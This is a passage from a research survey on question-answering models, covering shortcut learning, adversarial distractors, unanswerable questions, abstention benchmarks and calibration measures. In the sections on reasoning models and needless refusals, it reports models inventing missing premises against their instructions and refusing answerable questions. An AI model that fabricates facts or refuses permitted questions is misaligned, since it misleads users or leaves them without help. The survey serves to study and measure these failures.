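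At the largest setting, the program could try up to 7,680 versions of a question, and one wrong answer was enough to count as a failure, so this result does not mean that BERT gets half of all altered questions wrong. Welbl and colleagues also tried unrelated questions from SQuAD instead of edited ones, but these rarely fooled BERT. In one case that did, BERT gave "Catholic orthodoxy" a probability of 0.78 as the religion of the Normans, and 0.84 as the answer to a question about proof systems in computer science.

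BERT's confidence was still somewhat informative, averaging 72.9% on the original questions for which the search succeeded and 83.8% on the others. Training with unanswerable questions, as in SQuAD 2.0, also helped. With the same small search, replacing names succeeded for 34% of questions on a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 and 70% on one trained on SQuAD 1.1, although the second model could not abstain.

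Later work found similar weaknesses beyond BERT. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2021), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, tested twelve model configurations on sentences whose meaning had changed while most of their words stayed the same. The models consistently struggled with these sentences, whichever of four datasets they had trained on.

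### Word overlap and answer type

The usual explanation is that these models rely on shortcuts. In most SQuAD paragraphs, a model can find the answer by looking for a phrase of the right type, such as a person for "who", near words from the question. Training rewards this method whenever it gives the right answer, so it does little to teach the model to check the rest of the question.

In Jia and Liang's distractor for the question about which city Tesla moved to in 1880, Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881. The distractor contains "moved to" and "city" right next to a city's name, while the sentence about Tesla leaving for Prague contains neither. To answer Prague, a model has to distinguish Tesla from Tadakatsu and 1880 from 1881.

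Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, tested how well a simple program could answer questions using answer type alone. The program reads only the first word of the question and returns the first item of the matching type in the passage, for example the first person for "who" or the first date for "when". Its F1 was 30.0 on SQuAD 2.0, where BERT base scored 75.6, and 35.9 on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, where BERT scored 73.5.

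They also compared five BERT models, each trained on a different dataset. The more words a question shared with its passage, the more of the models answered it correctly. But on unanswerable questions, fewer models abstained when the overlap was high. Jia and Liang's data fit this too. Among the questions that a BiDAF system got right despite the distractor, 41.5% shared a sequence of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong.

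Welbl and colleagues showed that a model can learn a shortcut from its training data. If every training passage contains only one number, a model can answer every "how many" question by picking that number. They trained BERT base on passages with one candidate answer of the right type and tested it on passages with several. Its F1 on questions about numbers was 48.0, compared with 80.5 when the training and test passages came from the same mixture.

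Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, removed parts of the training data. The test questions stayed complete. On MCScript, which has two options per question, and on the high school part of RACE, a set of English exams with four, BERT Large had these accuracies:

| Training data | MCScript | RACE, high school |
|---|---|---|
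| Complete | 87.7% | 64.7% |
| Without passages | 76.8% | 51.5% |
| Without passages or questions | 72.5% | 45.3% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% |

BERT learned most of what it needed for MCScript from the answer options alone. This is partly by design, since MCScript covers everyday activities and many of its questions call for common sense. A person could also guess many of the answers without the story. This explanation is less convincing for RACE, because its exams are meant to test reading.

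Si and colleagues also gave a normally trained BERT passages that ended in gibberish made from the scrambled words of the question and the wrong options. Its accuracy on MCScript fell from 87.7% to 36.2%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so BERT seems to have chosen wrong options because their words now appeared in the passage.

Another of Sen and Saffari's experiments is harder to interpret. They replaced many of the correct answers in the training data with random text from the same passage. With half of the answers random, BERT's F1 on SQuAD's answerable questions was 73.9, compared with 78.5 with the original answers. With 90% random, it was still 32.1. Sen and Saffari conclude that some SQuAD questions are trivial. But the other 10% still includes thousands of correct examples, and the random answers have no consistent pattern for BERT to learn instead. Their conclusion does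 have some support, because F1 on TriviaQA, a dataset of similar size, fell to 0.0 with 90% random answers, which suggests that SQuAD is easier to learn.

Two results from the same study show how a model can seem to understand a question while relying on a shortcut. BERT scored higher on SQuAD 2.0 with the whole question removed (49.5) than with only its first word left (22.8), mainly because it did better on the unanswerable questions, where abstaining is correct. Sen and Saffari also negated the questions, so that "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who wasn't the Norse leader". The SQuAD model almost never repeated its original answer, as one would hope, but 85% of the training questions with "n't" were unanswerable, so it may have learned only to abstain when a question contains a negation. A model trained on Natural Questions, which lacks this pattern, mostly ignored the negation and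 gave the original answer.

### Training against shortcuts

Jia and Liang found that training BiDAF on automatically generated distractors helped mainly against distractors of the same kind. Its F1 on the distractor test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and changed the fake answers, for example replacing Jeff Dean with Charles Babbage. On this version the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original model. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a few familiar names.

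Feng and colleagues trained their model to be uncertain about shortened questions. They fine-tuned it to maximize

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃)).

The first sum rewards a high probability for the correct answer y to a normal input x. In the second, x̃ is a shortened input and H is entropy, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly over all possible answers. The weight λ sets how much the second sum counts. After this training, the Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. The average length of the shortened questions rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and people's F1 on them rose from 31.72 to 51.61. Accuracy on normal questions did not fall. Training on randomly shortened questions had no such benefit.

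Welbl and colleagues randomly replaced names in training questions and trained BERT to respond "no answer" to the altered questions. This cut the success rate of their search from 54.7% to 18.9%. The rate fell almost as much, from 51.7% to 20.7%, for names that were not used in this training, so BERT had not just memorized the replacements.

BERT's overall F1 on SQuAD 2.0 stayed at 76.5, with a rise from 76.0 to 80.7 on unanswerable questions and a drop from 77.1 to 72.2 on answerable ones. The model abstained more often, which by itself would make it seem harder to fool. But scores also rose on tests where every question has an answer and abstaining doesn't help. BERT's F1 on Jia and Liang's distractor test rose from 66.0 to 70.3, and BERT base, given similar training, went from 48.0 to 58.9 on the passages with several numbers. So at least some of the improvement came from relying more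 on the question.

Chen and Durrett changed the model instead of the data. Their model splits the question and the passage into parts, such as an action, who did it and when, and uses BERT to score how well each part of the question matches a part of the passage. It scored 47.1 on the altered paragraphs, compared with 39.2 for plain BERT, but lost about three points on normal SQuAD. The matches also make errors easier to trace, because a reader can see when the model pairs Super Bowl 50 with the Champ Bowl. Requiring names to match exactly raised F1 on the distractor test to 71.4, but the system then answered only 60% of the questions.

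A model that uses a shortcut may still be able to do the task without it. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) examines COPA, a test in which a model chooses the more likely cause or effect of an event. For example, the model must choose whether a man broke his toe because he dropped a hammer on his foot or because he got a hole in his sock. A model that saw only the two options chose correctly 59.6% of the time, partly because words such as "a" were more common in correct options. The researchers therefore wrote a second event for each pair of options, for which the other option was correct. If the man hid his feet, for instance, the hole in his sock is the more likely cause. Each option was now correct once and wrong once, so a model could not find the answer from the options' wording alone.

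BERT trained on the original data scored 83.9% on the questions that a model could solve from the options alone and 71.9% on the rest. After training on the balanced data, it scored 74.7% on the first group and 74.4% on the second. The small gain on the harder questions may have come from the balanced set being twice as large, since BERT scored only 72.8% on them when trained on a half-sized version. Overall accuracy fell by just two points, from 76.5% to 74.5%, so BERT could do most of the task without the cues.

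### Tests with real edits

A model may fail on the question "did", or on an encyclopedia article that ends with a sentence about the Champ Bowl, and still work well in practice, because such text is unlikely to occur there. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested models on changes that Wikipedia's editors had made. They took the passages from SQuAD and other datasets, found later versions of the same paragraphs, and kept those that still contained the reference answer.

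The real edits had little effect on BERT and its relatives. None of the 16 models lost more than about 1.5% of its F1 over all questions. Because an average can hide individual failures, Wu and colleagues collected edited passages on which these models had failed and tested newer models on them. The score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on the SQuAD 1.1 passages and from 80.1% to 75.1% on those from SQuAD 2.0.

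These drops partly reflect the selection of hard cases. Some passages may also have become unclear, since people who checked a similar sample could no longer find the correct answer in 14% of cases. On DROP, a dataset that requires counting and arithmetic, Wu and colleagues did not select for difficulty, and 13 open models lost 22% of their accuracy on average. But an edit that updates a figure can change the correct result of a calculation, so the measured loss may be too high.

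Training on edited passages helped here too, but only partly. DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, lost 15.8% of its F1 on the hard SQuAD 2.0 passages before retraining and 12.5% after. Training on artificial edits, such as changes to characters and words, sometimes worked even better than training on real ones. Artificial edits can therefore help improve a model even if they are a poor guide to how often it will fail.

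### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of Welbl and colleagues' search on the leading chat models of late 2026. Those models are much more capable than BERT, so its failure rates are a poor guide to theirs. Related tests from 2025 and 2026 have found some of the same behaviors in newer models, mostly ones less capable than the current leaders.

Distractors still mislead language models to some extent. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), adding a misleading document lowered a model's accuracy on medical exam questions from 35.1% to 24.6%. Single words can also mislead models. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), two models solved more math problems when a program suppressed words that influenced the output but were irrelevant to the problem. Feng and colleagues' model had the opposite problem, since it ignored words that mattered.

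Newer models also tolerate heavy cuts to their input. Users often put a few worked examples in a prompt to show a model what they want. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that a program could delete, on average, 65.3% of the characters in such prompts without changing the substance of the output. Larger models tolerated more, up to 87%. This is less worrying than Feng and colleagues' similar result, where deleting "Broncos" removed something the question needed. Worked examples repeat a lot of information, so a model that needs fewer of them has not necessarily missed anything.

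*SCOP* (2025) tested whether models could identify the sentences that support an answer. GPT-4o and other models sometimes answered correctly but picked the wrong sentences. For GPT-4o, this was over seven times as common when the answer required inference as when the passage stated it directly. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a changed answer would be, because a model might have used the right sentences but misreported them.

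Newer models can also do well on multiple-choice questions when they see only the options, as BERT did on MCScript. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) studies how models that reason in writing do this, and argues that it is not always a shallow trick. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it works out that the other three do not break down and infers that the question is about recycling. The first method would fail on many other questions, while the second uses real knowledge. To tell them apart, *BenchMarker* has models guess the missing question along with the answer, and another model judges whether the guess means the same as the original.

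## Questions that the passage does not answer

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its paragraph, but in practice people often ask about things a document does not mention. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) therefore added 53,775 unanswerable questions to the dataset to create SQuAD 2.0.

### Questions written to look answerable

For each paragraph, paid online workers wrote up to five new questions that it could not answer. The questions had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer to each. The workers also saw the original SQuAD questions, which encouraged them to write in the same style.

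One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty banning the hunting of right and gray whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph does not name the treaty, but a system that looks for the name of a law near "1937" will find the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the questions and sorted them by what made them unanswerable:

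| Type | Share | What the passage says | What the question asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 9% | Several hospital pharmacies outsource risky preparations | Which functions they have never outsourced |
| Antonym | 20% | The dinosaurs' extinction let rainforests spread | Whose extinction made rainforests decline |
| Entity swap | 21% | A sea level projection from the Third Assessment Report | The projection in the fourth report |
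| Mutual exclusion | 15% | BSkyB waived a charge for some subscribers | What BSkyB gave away unconditionally |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Union forces left Jacksonville and later returned | After which battle they left for good |
| Other | 24% | A 2011 study blamed *Y. pestis* for the Black Death | Who discovered *Y. pestis* |
| Answerable after all | 7% | – | – |

The best system at the time had an F1 of 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 89.5 for people. The same design had scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions are unanswerable and abstaining earns full marks on those. The best system's F1 was therefore closer to that of a system that never answers than to that of people. BERT, using a no-answer score, reached 83.1 later that year.

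For both systems and people, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions matched the planted answer exactly. Unanswerable questions made by a program were much easier to spot than those written by workers. The best system scored 89.6 when a program had swapped names, numbers and opposites into existing questions, 83.0 when the questions came from other paragraphs of the same article, and 67.6 on the workers' questions in the development set.

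### Why real questions go unanswered

The workers could see the paragraph and were trying to write misleading questions. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, studied questions from people who wanted to know the answer. Their main English source was Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches in which an annotator looks for the answer in a Wikipedia article. About half of its questions have no answer in the article.

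By January 2021, several models had passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0, but real questions remained harder, partly because people disagree about them. One leading model distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 94.1% accuracy on SQuAD 2.0, while another reached 82.5% on Natural Questions. Pairs of annotators agreed only 78.9% of the time on whether an article in Natural Questions contained an answer.

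Asai and Choi then examined 450 of the unanswerable questions in Natural Questions. The largest group, 38%, were too vague or garbled to have a single answer. Another 25% asked for a simple fact that the article did not give. A further 20% needed a longer explanation than any one paragraph offered, and 6% required combining facts from several places. For 8%, the article contained the answer but the annotators had missed it. The last 3% had a false premise, such as one asking which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, when none did.

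Most of these questions are reasonable, but the supplied text doesn't answer them. They are also harder to recognize as unanswerable than the vague questions. The model wrongly treated 7.2% of the vague questions as answerable, compared with 24.1% of the factual questions whose article lacked the answer. In one case, the model was asked who sang "Angel of My Life" and given an article about a different song, "My Life" by Billy Joel. It answered "Billy Joel" with a high confidence score. Abstaining would have been correct, but a better search would have helped the user more.

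### Multiple-choice questions with no right option

Shen and Kejriwal (2023), in *Quantifying confidence shifts in a BERT-based question answering system*, examined how a model's confidence changes when every option is wrong. They used RoBERTa models trained on two tests of common sense. HellaSwag asks which of four events is likely to come next, and Social IQA asks about social situations, with three options per question. Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to each option.

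Shen and Kejriwal altered the items in three ways, which they call probes:

1. The No-Question probe deletes the question and keeps the options. RoBERTa still chose the formerly correct option 66% of the time on HellaSwag and 46% on Social IQA, where random guessing would give 25% and 33%.
2. The Wrong-Question probe substitutes a question from another item. RoBERTa chose the formerly correct option 61% and 40% of the time.
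3. The No-Right-Answer probe keeps the question but replaces the correct option with one from another item. RoBERTa's average confidence had been 0.78 in the correct option on HellaSwag and 0.69 on Social IQA. In the replacement, it was 0.20 and 0.17.

In the third probe, most of the lost confidence moved to one of the original wrong answers rather than spreading evenly across the options, so RoBERTa's confidence in its choice appeared nearly as high as before.

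The first two results suggest that something in the wording of the options reveals the answer, as in the earlier experiments where BERT did well without seeing the question. The third is less surprising, because softmax only compares the options, and a wrong option about the right topic may reasonably get more probability than an unrelated sentence. But the third result does mean that high confidence is a poor sign that any option is right. When Shen and Kejriwal tried to separate altered items from normal ones by the model's highest probability, they were right 55% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

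RoBERTa had no way to decline to answer. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model that Shen and Kejriwal tested on 200 items from each dataset, declined 54% of the HellaSwag items that had no question, but an average of only 9.6% in the other five combinations of probe and dataset. A newer test, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), includes an option to abstain. Each question appears once with the correct answer among the options and once with another wrong answer in its place, so the test can detect both a model that abstains too often and one that always picks an answer.

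### Removing or replacing the passage

With chat models, researchers can simply ask for abstention in the prompt. Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, told six models to reply "Unanswerable" when unsure. They then removed the passage or replaced it with one from a random other question. The table shows how often the models abstained on SQuAD 2.0:

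| Model | Unanswerable question, original passage | Answerable question, original passage | Answerable question, no passage | Answerable question, random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 5.1% | 40.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.3% | 3.7% | 40.8% | 99.2% |
| Flan-T5 | 85.0% | 4.4% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Llama 2 | 82.0% | 44.7% | 59.5% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna | 64.9% | 21.1% | 49.4% | 94.9% |
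| Mistral | 24.9% | 0.8% | 13.3% | 84.1% |

All six models abstained more often with an irrelevant passage than with no passage. This makes some sense, because without a passage a model may reasonably answer from memory. For example, one question asks which German poet was descended from Huguenots, which can be answered without a particular document. An irrelevant passage makes it clearer that the answer should have come from the text.

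The first column is more worrying because GPT-3.5 abstained on only about half of the unanswerable questions when the passage was on topic, compared with nearly all questions when the passage was about something else. A related passage contains plausible wrong answers, as the SQuAD 2.0 workers intended.

QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, includes some that make no sense without the paper, such as questions about what "they" did or how "the models" performed. GPT-3.5 answered some of these without having seen the paper. For example, it said yes when asked whether "they" had evaluated their learned representations separately.

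The models did worst on yes/no questions. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions, none of the six models ever abstained when the passage was irrelevant. Without a passage, GPT-3.5 tended to answer yes. In the failures that Wen and colleagues checked, it answered yes to opposite questions, such as whether the hormone apelin is usually decreased in diabetes and whether it is usually increased. The prompt was part of the reason the models didn't abstain, since it instructed them to answer such questions only "Yes" or "No". When Wen and colleagues removed that instruction, Flan-T5 and Llama 2 abstained much more often.

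### Reasoning models and missing premises

A question can also lack a detail that the answer depends on. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of a dog owner whose vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give, but does not mention the dog's weight. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets and covers six reasons to abstain:

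- the context lacks a necessary detail
- it is unclear what the user means
- the question has a false premise
- nobody knows the answer
- the answer depends on personal views
- the answer may have changed since the model's training

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and mainly measured recall, meaning how often a model abstained when it should have. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Average recall barely changed with model size across versions of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

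Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the chat models they were trained from and found that abstention was 24% lower on average. It fell even in mathematics, where the reasoning models solved more of the answerable problems. In one test, the researchers deleted everything before the final question of a word problem, so that a model might see only a question about how many apples someone has left. The reasoning models often made up the missing part.

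Giving one of the models, s1.1, more room to reason raised its accuracy, but it abstained as often as before or less often. Its written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt, yet its final answers were definite. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, so longer reasoning does not always have this effect.

Models probably try to answer unanswerable questions because of their training. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding only clear right answers pushes models toward definite answers. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), a small Qwen model refused 30% of a set of unanswerable math problems before this kind of training and 8% after it. But *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports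 that models abstain more when a task lacks information if they are rewarded for efficient reasoning.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an invented premise. The task is to calculate how much a customer saves by buying an appliance through a television advertisement, but the problem leaves out a cost needed for the calculation. A reasoning model made up a shipping and handling charge of $9.99 and gave 6 as its final answer, even though the prompt included instructions to make no additional assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing.

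Liu and colleagues tested five fairly small reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 284 unanswerable problems based largely on math competitions. The models correctly abstained on between 16.9% and 54.2% of them. Only some of the failures were invented answers. The weakest model made up an answer for 27.8% of the problems and reasoned in circles on another 55.3% until it reached the 10,000-token limit. A user would notice the second kind of failure but could easily miss an invented charge.

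According to Liu and colleagues, the models often recognize that a problem is unanswerable but fail to act on it. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer, the model could say "I don't know" in more than half of the runs where it had been repeating its reasoning. When asked why a problem was unanswerable, the models often explained it correctly, but this is weaker evidence because the request reveals that the problem has no answer. Signals inside the models also suggest that they recognize unanswerable problems to some extent, and these signals can serve as a detector.

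Liu and colleagues used a program to decide when to interrupt a model and remind it not to guess. Abstention rose from 16.9% to 60.9% in the weakest model and from 54.2% to 78.2% in the strongest, while the models' accuracy on answerable problems fell by only 1.1 and 1.5 points. When the program cut the reasoning short without the reminder, one model's share of invented answers rose from 16.6% to 30.3%, presumably because the model had to give some answer.

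### A value withheld from a document

Newer models do much better when it is easy to see that the answer is missing. Şenol and colleagues ran a test with withheld values, using short documents about finance, law, medicine, news or technology in which the word "REDACTED" in brackets replaced the requested value. In August 2026 they tested fourteen models, from older ones such as GPT-4o to Claude 5 Sonnet, with reasoning switched off.

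For 259 of the documents, the models were also asked the same question with the value restored, because a model that refused everything would do perfectly on the redacted versions. Across all models, 96.6% of the responses to the redacted documents were abstentions or hedged answers, and 99.2% of the answers to the restored ones were correct. The models handled both versions properly in 95.8% of cases.

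These results look far better than those of the reasoning models on math problems, but the tasks are very different. The redaction marks exactly where the value is missing, whereas a missing premise may only become apparent during the calculation. A contract that never mentions a notice period is probably a harder test than one with the number blacked out. Şenol and colleagues also counted hedged answers as successes, and their test cannot show whether reasoning would have made the models less cautious.

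Recognizing that a document lacks the answer also seems to be a somewhat separate skill from recognizing a gap in one's own knowledge. Amazon's Nova Pro scored highest of the fourteen models on the redacted documents but came tenth on questions about invented people, places and works. With so few models, the relationship between the two skills is uncertain.

### The cost of needless refusals

A model can avoid inventing answers by never answering, so the abstention rate on unanswerable questions means little by itself. In Wen and colleagues' study, GPT-4o abstained on 98.6% of the unanswerable QASPER questions, which came with no passage. But it also abstained on 41.1% of the answerable ones, even though it had the right passage.

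AbstentionBench includes answerable questions for this reason, as *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out. That study used a sample of 8,220 prompts, 44.7% of them unanswerable. A model that always abstained would have 100% recall on this sample but only 44.7% precision, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, would be about 0.62. Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall because the precision of the models they tested was generally high. Their system prompt, which described when to abstain, raised recall without much loss of precision.

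Precision also depends on how common unanswerable questions are. *MARO* (2026) compared question-answering systems on 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions about Korean policy reports. In one run, system F refused all 10 unanswerable questions but also 18 answerable ones, so 18 of its 28 refusals (64%) were needless. If half of the questions had been unanswerable and F had refused at the same rates, only about 17% would have been needless. A test like SQuAD 2.0, where about half the questions are unanswerable, can therefore make a cautious system look better than it would to users who mostly ask answerable questions.

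Another system in the study, labeled C, never gave a clear refusal. Its responses usually included a statement that the reports did not contain the answer, followed by related information. How well C did on the unanswerable questions depends on whether these responses count as abstaining. Identifying refusals is also difficult to automate. On 80 responses to unanswerable questions, the language model that *MARO* used as a judge matched human judgments only 45 times, while a set of simple rules matched them 67 times.

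A model that declines to answer can still help by explaining what information is missing. The dog owner, for example, needs to know that the dose depends on the dog's weight. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model by rewarding it for declining when a question lacks information and for correctly explaining what is missing.

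## Whether a model's confidence can be trusted

A question-answering system can abstain whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, but this helps only if its wrong answers tend to have low confidence. For the older models in this section, confidence is the probability a model assigns to its answer, while for recent chat models it is often a percentage the model outputs when prompted for one.

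### Calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

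ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

Here B_m is the set of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives ten answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets seven right, then gives ten with a confidence of 0.6 and gets five right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0.1, and each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.15.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can also have a low ECE when its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the example, twelve of the twenty answers are right, so a confidence of 0.6 in every answer would reduce the ECE to zero.

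The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model in the example scores 0.255. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 would score 0.24, and giving the answers in each of the two groups a confidence equal to that group's true accuracy, 0.7 or 0.5, would score 0.23.

### Ranking, risk and coverage

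A model can also rank its answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it gives all twelve right answers a confidence of 0.99 and all eight wrong ones 0.98. Its average confidence is far above its accuracy of 60%, and its ECE is about 0.39. Yet rejecting answers with confidence below 0.985 would remove every wrong answer and keep every right one.

The usual measure of how well confidence ranks answers is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

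A system that can abstain is also judged by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. In the first example, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the model's coverage from 50% to 100% and its risk from 30% to 40%. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better. Many studies also report the highest coverage at which accuracy stays at 80% or more.

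### Predicting BERT's errors

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested how reliable BERT's confidence is when some questions differ from its training data. They trained BERT base on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets (NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions). Every question was supposed to have an answer in its passage. BERT's exact-match score was 81% on SQuAD and between 18% and 48% on the other datasets.

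When BERT gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on another dataset. This makes probability a less reliable way to rank answers when a test mixes questions from both. A threshold slightly above 0.6 would reject SQuAD answers that are usually right and keep answers from the other dataset that are wrong about half the time.

Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a second, much smaller model to predict whether BERT's answer was right. This error predictor was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. Its training data consisted of 1,600 SQuAD questions that BERT had not seen and 1,600 questions from one of the other datasets, but never the one in the test. The results are averages over all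 20 pairs of datasets:

| Source of confidence | Area under the curve | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's probability | 20.5 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| BERT's probability, after training on 2,000 outside questions as well | 19.6 | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD only | 19.3 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and outside questions | 18.5 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
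| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 9.6 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The last row follows from BERT's accuracy. BERT answered about 59.9% of the mixed questions correctly, so even with a perfect ranking it could answer at most 59.9 / 0.8 = 74.9% of them at 80% accuracy. The error predictor closed about 30% of the gap between BERT's own probability and this limit.

Running BERT 30 times with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and giving the predictor the averaged probabilities, raised the share of questions BERT could answer at 80% accuracy to 60.0%. But this takes 30 times as much computation.

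Removing passage length from the predictor's inputs lowered its coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%. Longer passages contain more possible answers, but length also differs a lot between datasets, so the predictor may partly have learned to recognize unfamiliar material. It had almost no advantage over BERT's probability when the test questions came entirely from SQuAD or entirely from other datasets.

Some of the apparent confident errors were not errors. In a test with TriviaQA, Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 answers that the predictor had confidently accepted but exact match had marked wrong. In 62 cases, BERT had given a valid alternative or a slightly different span. In a similar test with HotpotQA, this was true of 34.

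The predictor works better if it also receives information about the text itself. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, added the average of the reading model's final token vectors, which reflects what the question and passage are about. On SQuAD mixed with Natural Questions, this raised coverage at 80% accuracy from 53.4% to 59.1%. Also adding the vector for a passage reworded by translating it into another language and back raised coverage to 60.7%.

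### Why unanswerable questions did not help

Kamath and colleagues found that training BERT on the unanswerable questions of SQuAD 2.0 made almost no difference to how well the model abstained. The error predictor's area under the curve was 18.4 with the BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 and 18.5 with the original BERT. Using BERT's own probability instead of the error predictor, the areas were 20.8 and 20.5, respectively.

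The reverse, using low confidence to identify the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, did not work well either. The error predictor reached an exact match of 54.0 and BERT's probability reached 53.1, while always picking the more common type of question would have scored 48.9.

The two tasks require different information. Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 look like the answerable ones, so to abstain correctly, a model has to check whether the passage supports an answer. TriviaQA questions differ from those BERT was trained on, but the passage usually contains the answer, and BERT finds it about half the time. To abstain correctly on these, a model has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

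### Generated answers

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) studied generative models, mainly UnifiedQA, a T5 model fine-tuned on many question-answering datasets. They computed the probability of each candidate answer and divided it by the total for all candidates. Asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, the model gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and the correct answer, "photosynthesis", 0.00.

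The wording of an answer also had a large effect on its probability. In a question about someone who had practiced for months before a driving test, the correct answer "devoted" had a probability of 0.04, while "dedicated" had 0.94. Adding the probabilities of several paraphrases reduces this problem.

A simpler correction is temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a number τ before the softmax. In the earlier example with invented scores, BERT gave "Prague" a probability of 94% from scores of 6, 3 and 2. With τ = 2, the scores become 3, 1.5 and 1, and the probability falls to 74%. "Prague" is still the most probable answer, so accuracy stays the same.

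Jiang and colleagues reduced the ECE on multiple-choice questions from 0.095 to 0.044 by combining temperature scaling with paraphrases, retrieved text and extra training on comparing candidates. On extractive questions it only fell from 0.114 to about 0.10, perhaps because the candidate spans are harder to compare; the candidates for one question included both "public official" and "public officials". The temperature of 1.35 that they had tuned on other datasets also made the model underconfident on the test questions, for which 1.13 would have been best.

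These errors look small partly because Jiang and colleagues included every candidate answer, not just the one the model chose. Most answers to a multiple-choice question are wrong, and a wrong answer given a probability near zero counts as well calibrated.

### Systems that search for their own passages

If a system retrieves passages first, its answer can be wrong because the search failed. Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale*, combine the confidence of the search component with that of the reading model:

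P(answer | question) = Σ P(passages | question) × P(answer | question, passages)

When a model answers questions from retrieved passages, it is usually overconfident about irrelevant ones, because the passages it was trained on all contained an answer. One system, asked what is in a Pat O'Brien hurricane, which is a cocktail, retrieved a text about a gap in stormy weather and answered "good weather" with a confidence of 0.49.

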